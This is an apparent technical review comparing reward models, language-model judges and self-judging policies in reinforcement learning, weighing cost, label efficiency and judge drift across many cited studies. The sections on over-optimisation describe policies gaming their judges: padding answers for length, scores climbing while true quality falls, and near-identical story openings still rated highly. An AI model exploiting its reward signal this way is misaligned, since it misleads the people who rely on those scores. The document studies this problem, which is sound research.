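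Engineers can also reduce the delay from judging by starting it while the policy is still working. In *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, this cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round. A separate judge on its own GPUs can do this without slowing the policy, though those GPUs may be idle at other times. A self-judging policy has to divide the same GPUs between answering and scoring. Group ranking is harder to overlap with answering, because it can't begin until the slowest answer is finished.

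### Scores straight from a language model

A language model can also give a score without writing a verdict. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tried this at Google well before URPO. They asked a language model to rate an answer from 1 to 10. Rather than have it write a rating, they took the probability that it assigned to each of the ten possible ratings and computed the average:

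$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x).$$

If the model gives a rating of 6 a probability of 0.2, a 7 a probability of 0.5 and an 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is the weighted average, $1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1$. The scores were then rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The model needs one pass per answer, as a scalar reward model does, and the averages produce far fewer ties than whole-number ratings.

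Having a language model score rollouts directly removes two steps from the pipeline, labelling preference data and training a reward model. Lee and colleagues tested the effect on summaries of Reddit posts. In one run, a small model labelled pairs of summaries, and a reward model trained on those labels scored the rollouts. In the other, the same small model scored the rollouts directly. People preferred the directly scored policy to the SFT baseline 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained with a reward model. When the two policies were compared with each other, people preferred the directly scored one 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suspected that the reward model did not fully learn the labeller's judgement and became less accurate as the policy's answers changed.

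A second test, on helpful conversation, used a form of self-evaluation in which the judge was a frozen copy of the policy's starting checkpoint and generated no text. People preferred the trained policy to that checkpoint 66% of the time.

When the same team had models label pairs of responses, writing out the reasoning first improved agreement with people only modestly. The gain was 1.2 to 1.4 points with a simple prompt and less reliable with a detailed one. Those were 2023 models, and today's reasoning models may gain more from thinking before they judge.

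A direct judge has to score every rollout, so a large one uses a lot of computation throughout training. To save computation, Lee and colleagues chose the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family as the direct judge. It agreed with people's choices between summaries 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest. With a separate reward model, a large model can label the preference data once, and a small reward model can then score the rollouts. This is the main economic argument for a separate reward model, and it gets stronger the more rollouts a team plans to score and the more policies it plans to train.

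*PAIR* (2026) reads rewards for the steps of an agent's work from internal activations that the system has already computed and stored. Each score takes about 0.2 milliseconds, so a run with 770,000 scores needs about two and a half minutes of scoring, compared with an estimated 107 GPU-hours for a language model that writes its judgements. The method needs two small probes, trained beforehand, but no second large network. It therefore uses little memory, like self-evaluation, and little compute per score, like a scalar model.

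### Fewer comparisons, or a faster judge

*RankBuffer* (2026) reduces the number of comparisons needed from a slow, high-quality judge by reusing old ones. For each training prompt, it stores a few earlier answers, initially four, in order from worst to best. The judge reads these with a new rollout and outputs only the rollout's place among them. If several rollouts get the same place, one more call ranks them against each other.

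Suppose eight rollouts fall into the five gaps in groups of 0, 1, 3, 3 and 1. The judge makes eight calls to place them and two more to rank the groups of three, for a total of ten calls instead of 28. The final ranking is converted to evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1, which avoids ties. As the policy improves, its better answers join the stored set and unused ones drop out.

The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter policy and a separate 30-billion-parameter judge. The score is an average over four benchmarks.

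| Method | Judge calls | Judge tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 31,374 | 25.0 million | 53.1 |
| RankBuffer | 36,861 | 88.8 million | 57.3 |
| Every pair | 104,028 | 200.8 million | 57.7 |

RankBuffer nearly matched the full comparison with less than half the tokens. It needed about as many judge calls as one-at-a-time scoring but 3.5 times as many tokens, because the judge rereads the stored answers for every rollout. The judge model also graded all four benchmarks, so some of the 4-point gain over one-at-a-time scoring may reflect its preferences. A self-judging policy could use this method too, but an earlier version of the policy would have ranked the stored answers.

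A team can instead make the judge faster. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system for the shopping site Taobao that writes a short explanation for each suggested product. Its judge imitates a panel of reviewers. Seven evaluators each check one quality, such as relevance, accuracy or appeal, and a senior reviewer combines their results into a grade of superior, average or bad, so each explanation requires eight judgements. The developers considered this too slow for reinforcement learning and the three grades too coarse to learn from.

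They therefore distilled the panel into a scalar model, a faster model trained to reproduce its grades. They started with the judge's trained weights, replaced the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and trained the model to score superior explanations above average ones and average ones above bad ones. When they trained the policy against this model, people rated 40.7% of its explanations as high quality, compared with 36.0% for the previous system. Training the policy against a scalar model that learned from each example separately, without comparing grades, gave 37.6%.

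The saving must come from replacing eight judgements with one pass, because the distilled model has nearly the same weights as the judge it started from and so needs about as much memory. The report gives no timings, and its developers didn't train a policy against the full panel, so neither the time saved nor any loss of quality is known. They dealt with the slowness of a language-model judge by using a separate scalar reward model.

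### Staff time

With a separate reward model, a team has the extra work of collecting or choosing preference data, running another training job, testing the result and recording which version of the reward model trained which policy. The survey on reward models lists serving, monitoring, refreshing and updating among the costs that continue after training. It also notes that building the data can cost more than training on it, and that a reward model trained by reinforcement learning can cost nearly as much as the policy.

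A team can spread the work of collecting data and training a judge across several policies, as OpenAI did, or skip it by using a suitable published judge.

Lu and colleagues argue that the usual pipeline is cumbersome and inefficient because it uses several models with different training recipes. They write that URPO requires "only one model in memory and a single training job", but they report no hardware, running time or staff hours to show how much this saves. Their run did need only one model in memory, because they trained without a KL penalty and so needed no reference model. By the accounting above, a 7-billion-parameter run of this kind takes 112 GB, compared with 126 GB with a separate judge of the same size.

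Using a single training job doesn't remove all the work of building a judge. The team still has to collect and clean the preference data, and practice at judging takes up about a third of the rollouts in the main run. The policy has to generate all of those rollouts, whereas a scalar reward model is trained on existing text. The settings for judging and answering also become hard to tune separately. Lu and colleagues tried eight mixtures of training data, and with one network, each mixture means training the policy again. With a separate judge, a team can try out mixtures by training only the judge.

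Self-evaluation probably adds more time to debugging than to any other part of the work. Suppose answers start getting worse after 400 updates while the rewards keep rising. With a frozen judge, an engineer can rescore saved answers from any point in the run and look for the kinds of answers it overrates. If the policy is the judge, the judge changes with every update. Reproducing all the scores exactly would mean keeping the weights from all 400 updates, which at 14 GB each is 5.6 TB. Keeping every twentieth version takes only 280 GB but loses the exact judge behind most of the scores. The engineer also can't correct the judge separately, because any training that improves its judging changes the policy's answers too.

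This sort of difficulty raises hardware costs when it makes runs fail. The reinforcement learning in *CantoneseLLM v2* used 1,697 GPU-hours on successful runs and 775 on failed ones, nearly a third of the total. Those runs used rewards that a program could check, which are about the easiest kind to debug. Even one more failed run caused by a self-judging policy could cost more than the policy saved on memory.

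Self-evaluation probably saves little staff time, and may add some, if a team already has a suitable reward model. It could easily save time overall for a team that would otherwise have to train a large model from scratch to give written judgments.

### A measurement that would settle it

Xie and colleagues come closest to the right experiment, because they changed only the judge and reported both judging time and total run time. However, they did not test a policy that judges itself. A fuller version would train the same starting policy on the same prompts four times, each time with a different judge: a scalar model of the policy's size, a written judge of the same size, a frozen copy of the policy, and the current policy. All four judges would learn from the same preference data. At least one pair, a frozen separate judge and the current policy, should produce scores in the same way, perhaps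 by Lee and colleagues' averaging, to separate the effect of sharing weights from the effect of the score's form.

Each run should stop when its answers reach the same quality, as rated by people, because a judge that takes less compute per update can still take more in total if it needs twice as many updates. The researchers would then report peak memory, elapsed time and total GPU-hours, including the hours spent training the judge and the hours lost to failed runs. They should repeat the comparison with a larger separate judge, where self-evaluation could save the most. The engineers would also have to log their own hours, since that is the one figure that can't be calculated.

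## Which arrangement gets more out of the same data

Self-evaluation could offset its costs by needing fewer human labels. Experiments so far suggest that training on a wider mix of data can improve a judge, but they give much weaker evidence that the judge must share weights with the policy to benefit. A separate reward model can learn from most of the same data, and a small number of labels can improve it considerably.

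### The complaint about data silos

In the standard pipeline, preference data train only the reward model, while example answers and open-ended prompts train only the policy. Lu and colleagues call these "data silos". They argue that judging and answering draw on similar skills, so a network trained to do both might get better at each.

When the reward model and policy are separate, each still learns something from the other's training data. InstructGPT's reward model started as an SFT model, so it had already learned from example answers. Preference data also reach the policy, though only as scores. If a labeller rejected an answer for a factual mistake, the policy never trains on that comparison, but it gets lower scores for answers that the reward model treats as similar.

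Lu and colleagues tested the complaint by changing the data mixture URPO used to train Qwen2.5-7B. In the last row of the table, the RewardBench score is for the reward model, and the other two are for the policy trained with it.

| Training data | RewardBench | AlpacaEval | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.22 | 41.61 | 24.73 |
| Problems and open-ended prompts | 62.39 | – | – |
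| Preferences and open-ended prompts | 84.70 | 43.11 | 28.58 |
| Preferences and problems | 85.15 | 31.43 | 35.03 |
| Twice as much preference data as problems | 85.31 | – | – |
| All three in equal parts | – | 44.84 | 35.66 |
| Separate generative reward model | 83.55 | 42.24 | 32.66 |

Preference data made by far the biggest difference to judging. Without it, the policy still solved problems and scored its own answers, but its RewardBench score was only about 5 points above the base model's. On Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench with deliberately misleading pairs, the policy got 48.9% right, no better than guessing. This supports Lu and colleagues' argument that a self-judging policy needs outside labels.

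Raising the ratio of preference data to problems from 1:1 to 2:1 added only 0.16 points. That figure averages four categories that moved by one to three points in different directions, so the gain is probably noise. The team drew on five public datasets, and a team with only a few thousand labels might gain much more from doubling them.

### Extra data or shared weights

URPO scored 85.15 as a judge, against 83.55 for the separate judge, but the gain may come from the training data and not from merging the two roles. Lu and colleagues present it as evidence that URPO produces a better judge. However, the separate judge trained only on preference data, while URPO's training also included maths and coding problems. A team could train a separate judge on the same problems, as Lu and colleagues recommend.

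The breakdown by category also makes the reasoning practice look less important. URPO's whole lead comes from Chat Hard, where it got 336 of 456 pairs right and the separate judge got 291. On reasoning questions, URPO was about 2 points worse. The run with no maths or coding problems also beat the separate judge, scoring 84.70. That run is better evidence for merging because its only extra data were unlabelled prompts, but its lead of 1.15 points is small and comes from one run of each.

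URPO's two headline results come from different training runs. The RewardBench score of 85.15 comes from a run without open-ended prompts, in which the policy never graded its own answers. That run scored 31.43 on AlpacaEval, ten points below the base model. The AlpacaEval score of 44.84 comes from a run on an equal mixture of all three kinds of data, for which Lu and colleagues give no RewardBench score. They come closest to showing that one model can both judge and answer well with a run on preferences and open-ended prompts, which scored slightly higher than the separate-judge pipeline on both benchmarks but 4 points lower in maths.

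URPO's lead of 2.6 points also depends on the mixture of data. Lu and colleagues tried three other mixtures of all three kinds of data, which scored between 42.11 and 42.86 on AlpacaEval. The pipeline with a separate judge scored 42.24, so the lead nearly disappears with those mixtures. URPO's wins from three other starting points suggest that the lead isn't pure luck, but some of it probably comes from reporting the best of several mixtures.

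Even a real lead on RewardBench might not produce better answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

### Teaching a reward model from example answers

A team can use example answers and preference data together and still keep its reward model. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object, much as Lu and colleagues do, that the standard reward model never trains directly on example answers, even though these contain information about what people like. They train a separate reward model on both kinds of data.

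The method alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model. The reward model learns from preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. It also takes an example answer $y_E$ and an answer $y_\pi$ from the current policy, and changes its weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x, y_E) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x, y_\pi),$$

which raises the example's score and lowers the policy's. Each example thus works like a preference pair that nobody had to label, with the policy's answer as the loser. This is reasonable early on, when the examples are better. If the policy overtakes them, the reward model will learn to mark down the better answer.

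Li and colleagues use a simplified setting to show how the standard pipeline can waste data. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and 90 of 100 example answers are A. SFT gives A a probability of 0.9. Four people then compare the two answers, and only one prefers A, which suggests a probability of 0.25. The standard pipeline in effect multiplies these estimates, so the four comparisons count for as much as the 100 examples. This gives $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$ for A and $0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.075$ for B, or 75% for A after rescaling. The joint method pools the counts and gives A a probability of $(90 + 1)/(100 + 4) = 87.5\%$.

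In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, 10,000 example answers and 5,000 preference pairs, an outside reward model scored the joint method's answers at 1.17 on average and the standard pipeline's at 0.71. Doubling the preference data raised the standard pipeline's average to 0.90, still well below the joint method's with half as much. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the joint method scored 72.6 on RewardBench, compared with 71.2 for ordinary training. The gain came almost entirely from reasoning questions. The joint method needs more computation because the reward model has to keep training as the policy changes.

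More recent work gets a reward from example answers alone. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a Gemma 3 4B policy trained this way on 4,000 examples won 61.8% of its comparisons with the original chat model, while SFT alone won 50.1%. The improvement came from answers meant for children, and answers for adults were no better than after SFT.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two uses of the same reference answers. SFT on the references slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score on 20 benchmarks, from 55.0 to 54.7, while reinforcement learning with a reward model that scores how closely an answer resembles the reference raised it to 60.9. That reward model had already trained on a huge collection of answers from many different models, so the references weren't its only source of information.

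### Making each label go further

A reward model can score as many new answers as a team has the compute to generate, so one human choice can influence many updates. A self-judging policy can do the same, but plain DPO can't.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested how much training data a separate reward model could get from its labels. The policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and a simulated person chooses between two answers to each prompt. The reward model learns from these 64 choices, then pairs the answers it scores highest and lowest for each prompt as additional training data. It also selects two pairs for each of 64 new, unlabelled prompts. The policy therefore gets 256 training pairs from 64 choices.

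The best-performing version also chooses which pairs of answers to show the person. The reward model has 100 small additional networks that predict the person's choice, and the system shows the pair on which their predictions vary most. If the task is to classify a comment as positive or negative, the reward model would learn more from a choice between "positive" and "neutral" than from one between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which would teach it almost nothing.

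With fewer than 20,000 choices, this system matched a conventional pipeline that used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, but the results weren't competitive. This counts against DPO-style training more than against self-evaluation, because that version of the policy didn't judge its own answers. The tenfold reduction in data may be smaller with real people, because the same reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, made all the choices and graded the finished policies.

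A reward model can also label data for itself. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, trained a reward model on 15% of a preference dataset and had it label the rest. For each answer, the model estimates the probability that the answer is good. It first trains on pairs with one answer above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. When too few of those pairs remain, it trains on pairs whose probabilities differ by at least 0.3, such as 0.95 and 0.60, where both answers seem good but one seems better. Training stops when too few of these remain as well.

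The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Llama 3 8B.

| Dataset | 15% of labels | After self-labelling | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Summaries | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Stack Overflow | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

Across these datasets and three starting models, self-labelling added an average of 7.9 points and finished 0.3 points below training on all the labels. Huang and colleagues also used some of the reward models to train policies with PPO. When GPT-4 graded the results, the policies trained with self-labelled reward models beat the SFT baseline and did about as well as those trained with fully labelled ones.

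This result is a little surprising because the model's own labels contain no new human judgement. One explanation is that its confident labels are more accurate than its average label, so training on them strengthens patterns it had only weakly learned. Another is that the first model needed more training. An accuracy of 56.9% is barely better than guessing, and on Stack Overflow 15% of the labels worked as well as all of them. Training the first model for longer on the same labels would help distinguish these explanations.

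Self-labelling can also entrench mistakes. A reward model that consistently scores long answers higher will label pairs the same way, then learn from those labels. The same can happen with a policy that judges its own answers. DeepSeek's claim that V4 needs few annotations seems plausible given these results, though the saving need not come from shared weights. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) extends self-labelling by having a reward model improve itself on the policy's rollouts during reinforcement learning.

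### Using a reward model on a different policy

Using one reward model for several policies mostly saves computation rather than data, because a team can reuse the same preference labels to train a second self-judging policy. It also saves data when the labels are private, because a published reward model lets other teams benefit from labels they can't access. How much they benefit depends on how well the reward model works with a policy it wasn't built for.

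Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. Most items have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. In a separate test that didn't train the policy, each reward model chose the best of 16 finished answers. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models. The last two columns use different sets of benchmarks, so their scores aren't comparable.

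| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with preference data matching the PPO prompts (9 models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, with other preference data (2 models) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3 models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among finished answers, but the policy learned little from them, even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training. A Tulu-based reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark did as well as one that scored 68.7. Malik and colleagues advise teams to reuse the data and training method behind a good reward model, but to start from a checkpoint related to their own policy instead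 of using the finished model.

A self-judging policy gets this match automatically, which favours self-evaluation. But the match also has a drawback, as Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do.

The spread of a reward model's scores may partly explain how well it trains a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a more accurate reward model can train a policy less effectively if it gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores. The spread depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so different policies do best with different reward models.

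Dou and colleagues got better results with transfer. They took five published reward models and used each to train four policies from the InternLM, Llama and Qwen families. The average over 20 benchmarks rose in 18 of the 20 combinations, by up to 4 points. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 even helped a Qwen policy slightly more than a Llama one. However, some of the averages obscure drops in particular skills. For example, one InternLM reward model raised the Llama policy's average by 0.7 points but cut its coding score from 70.7 to 59.2. The experiment also doesn't show how much more each policy would have gained from a reward model built for it.

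Transfer may be easier when the reward model only has to choose between finished answers. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) refined a reward model on answers from a Llama policy, then used it in a round of DPO for a Mistral policy. The refinement improved the Mistral policy's AlpacaEval result by up to 4.8 points. This is consistent with the best-of-16 results, but it is only one more case.

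Retraining a reward model on public preference data avoids the mismatch in weights but leaves a mismatch in answers, since other models wrote most of the answers in that data. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) measured the effect by training reward models on two sets of answers to the same prompts, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better answer in each pair. The reward model trained on the policy's own answers led to a policy with a 26.8% win rate, compared with 22.4% for the one trained on answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but didn't improve the policy's score on a medical benchmark. GPT-4.1 was also the grader, so the additional data may mostly have trained the policy to write answers that GPT-4.1 prefers. URPO's practice at judging could suffer from the same mismatch.

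### A fair comparison on the same data

Researchers could train the same starting model in four ways, changing one thing at a time, to separate the value of the data from that of shared weights.

| Run | Separate judge learns from | Policy learns from | Scores for open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Preferences | Problems and prompts | Separate judge |
| B | Preferences and problems | Problems and prompts | Separate judge |
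| C | Preferences and problems | Problems, prompts and practice at judging | Separate judge |
| D | No separate judge | Problems, prompts and practice at judging | The policy |

Lu and colleagues compared A with D. Comparing A with B would measure how much the judge gains from reasoning problems, and comparing B with C would measure how much practice at judging improves the policy's answers. Only comparing C with D would test self-evaluation, and for a fair test the separate judge in C would have to keep learning throughout the run, as the policy does in D.

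The researchers should repeat all four runs with perhaps 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 preference pairs, and spend the same effort finding a good mixture for each run. They should test judging and answering on the same checkpoint, using new human comparisons of the policies' own answers. They could then measure how many labels each arrangement needs to reach a given quality. If D needs far fewer labels than C, sharing weights saves data. If they need about the same number, a team can keep its separate judge and get the same benefit by training the policy on the preference data.

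## Whether the judge should stay fixed while the policy changes

A reward model usually stays frozen while the policy trains against it, whereas when a policy judges itself, every update also changes the judge. Supporters of self-evaluation count this as an advantage, because a frozen judge can become less accurate as the policy's answers change. Experiments show this happens in some runs but not all. But several recent methods also update a separate reward model during training. The drawback of any changing judge is that scores from different points in the run no longer measure quite the same thing.

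### How a fixed judge goes wrong

Suppose that longer answers were usually better in a reward model's training data, because they covered more of the question. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. At first this works, and the policy writes fuller answers. Later it writes answers longer than any in that data. The extra length is padding, but the scores keep rising. The judge has not changed, but training for high scores has moved the policy to answers where length no longer indicates quality.

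Random error in the scores is a milder problem. If a judge's score $s$ is the true quality $q$ plus independent noise that averages zero, and both follow a normal distribution, then the expected quality of an answer with that score is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \bar{q} + (s - \bar{q})\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})},$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average quality. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. The policy improves less than its scores suggest, but a higher score still means a better answer. So if quality falls while scores rise, simple noise can't be the whole explanation.

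*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that training a policy against a judge for too long lowers the real quality of its answers, a problem called over-optimisation. Tracking this with human raters would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models on those labels, then used them to train a policy with PPO. As training continued, the smaller judge's scores kept climbing, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell.

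The gold score followed a simple curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, a measure of how far the policy has moved. Then

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, is zero. This gives

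$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d^* = e \approx 2.72$, a KL divergence of about 7.4. At that distance, the policy's answers are typically around 1,600 times as likely as they were under the starting policy. If training continues to $d = 7.39$, the gain falls back to zero.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. If $\beta$ is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the peak moves to a KL divergence of 20 and the gain rises to 1.79. A better judge therefore delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't help, because it had about the same effect on gold scores as stopping the run early.

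The gold judge in the experiment was also a learned model, so the curves don't show how well its scores match what people want. The reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve used for RLHF with a separate reward model to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

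### More labels allow more training

How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much preference data the judge learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in quality is at most

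$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. This share determines how useful a comparison on one prompt is for judging answers to another. If $p$ is 0.01 and there are 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7. Moving the policy beyond a KL divergence of 8.7 can't raise this limit, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the judge's mistakes. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the logarithm to 11.0 but increase the largest possible gain by only 12%.

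To test the pattern, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The predicted logarithmic growth with the amount of data explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

The limit holds however a team uses the comparisons, so in this simplified case a judge can't exceed it by labelling more answers itself. Real models might exceed it, because the derivation assumes that the starting policy has no information about quality, while pretraining gives a model a good deal of information about what people like. Whether a self-updating judge can keep improving may depend on how much of that information it hasn't yet used.

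### Higher scores for worse stories

The best recent evidence on written judgements comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov's *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). They trained policies to write short stories, which no program can check. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, labelled by readers' votes. It relabelled other pairs of human-written stories, and they trained smaller judges on those labels. They used GRPO to train judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, and imitation to train judges that gave only the verdict.

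Each policy wrote two stories per prompt, a frozen judge picked the better one, and the policy was updated with DPO before writing more. Every ten steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with those from other versions and runs. Raychev and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A policy with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons.

The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter policy did with four judges of the same size.

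| Judge | Peak gold rating | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, reasons first | 803 | 501 at step 460 |
| Off the shelf, reasons first | 542 | 542 at step 460 |
| Trained, verdict only | 961 | Ahead of its off-the-shelf version throughout |
| Off the shelf, verdict only | 476 | Behind its trained version throughout |

Training the judge made the policy much better at its peak. But with the trained judge that reasoned first, the gold judge's rating of the policy fell by about 300 points between steps 320 and 460, which means the gold judge would prefer the earlier version's story about 85% of the time. Over the same steps, the training judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, so anyone who watched only that rating would have thought the stories were still improving.

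At step 460 this policy was even slightly behind the one trained with the off-the-shelf judge, but that result is fragile, because ten steps earlier this policy was ahead, 577 to 414. Its decline from its own peak is much clearer than which of the two policies was better at the end.

Accuracy on a fixed test didn't identify the best judge for training a policy. Among versions of the reasoning judge saved during its training, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Reasoning judges were also more accurate than verdict-only judges at every size, yet policies trained with verdict-only judges reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Those policies also lost an average of only 60 points from their peak to the end of training, compared with 130 for the others. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so reasoning itself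 may not explain these results.

Part of the reason may be that people wrote all the stories in the test pairs, whereas in training the judge compared stories from a policy that had already adapted to the judge's preferences. Two judges with the same error rate can also affect the policy very differently, depending on whether their errors fall on pairs that change it a lot or a little.

A stronger policy may reach a fixed judge's weak points sooner. With the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320. Gao and colleagues found no such effect. Their 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and moved less far in the same number of steps. The two experiments used different kinds of judge and different training algorithms,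 so it isn't clear when policy size matters.

Some of the rises and falls in these ratings may not match what readers would think, because the gold judge is itself a frozen judge with blind spots. At its peak, the policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line, and the gold judge still rated it highly. A person reading a few hundred of them would surely object. The gold judge agreed with readers' votes 79% of the time on human-written stories, but nobody tested it against people on the policies' stories. When a different large Qwen model compared the two kinds of policy, it preferred the verdict-only side in only 42 of 80 cases.

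### A fixed judge that stayed accurate

Frozen judges don't always fail. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems for 100 GRPO steps. Their 26-billion-parameter judge read each solution and gave the probability that the final answer was correct, without seeing the answer key. Before training, they adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 labelled solutions by other models, then froze the judge.

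The researchers did have the answer key, so they could check the judge on all 25,600 solutions the policy wrote during training. A judge is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the solutions it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. This judge's average calibration error was 0.074. Its average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, and there was no sign that the policy had learned to inflate it.

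| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Frozen judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Solutions grew by about a quarter during training. The extra length was probably useful working and not a sign of a problem, because solutions grew by the same amount when the policy trained on the answer key.

The judge did worse on hard problems. In a second run, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only the 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The judge gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the solutions were correct. Its probabilities suited a mixture of easy and hard problems, and these were nearly all hard. The policy doesn't seem to have caused the overconfidence, because the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, against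 75.3% with the answer key, a gap small enough to be chance.

Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest readjusting the judge's probabilities with about a hundred labelled solutions to hard problems. This would change only two numbers in the formula that turns its raw output into a probability, so it is about the smallest update a judge can have. It could correct overconfidence but not a bad ranking, such as one that favours padded essays, because the formula keeps answers in the same order.

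This result is compatible with the one on stories, because a solution has a right answer, which gives the policy fewer ways to make bad work look good. The judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy, and the run lasted only 100 steps. The 4-billion-parameter story-writing policy was still improving at step 100. For a short run on a task with definite answers, a good frozen judge may be enough.

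### Fresh labels

The obvious way to keep a judge current is to collect new human comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the judge on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. Suppose a policy travels a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the gain becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

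In the earlier example, a policy that moved to $d = 7.39$ with one judge had no net gain. Replacing the judge once, halfway, gives a gain of $0.5 \times 7.39 \times \log 2 \approx 2.56$, nearly twice the best possible with a single judge. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expected the formula to fail for very short stages. The calculation also assumes that someone will pay for new labels at every stage.

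Old labels can sometimes keep a judge current without new ones. At every step, Wang and colleagues, the Alibaba team that trained judges on written critiques, updated their critique-scoring model on examples that came with human critiques, then used it to score the rest. The updates reused the same human critiques, and only the machine-written ones were new, so no new labelling was needed. Answers that a program can verify provide a similar check on Kimi K2's critic.

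### A policy that judges its own judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* proposes a way to update the judge without human labels. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the policy writes answers and judges them. The paper adds a third task, in which the policy compares its own judgements to find the better ones. DPO then trains the policy on pairs of judgements as well as pairs of answers.

Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, this produced a better policy than either the plain self-rewarding loop or SPPO, a method that relies heavily on human feedback. The policy's judgements also moved closer to those of people and of GPT-4, whereas the plain loop's judge had barely improved after four rounds.

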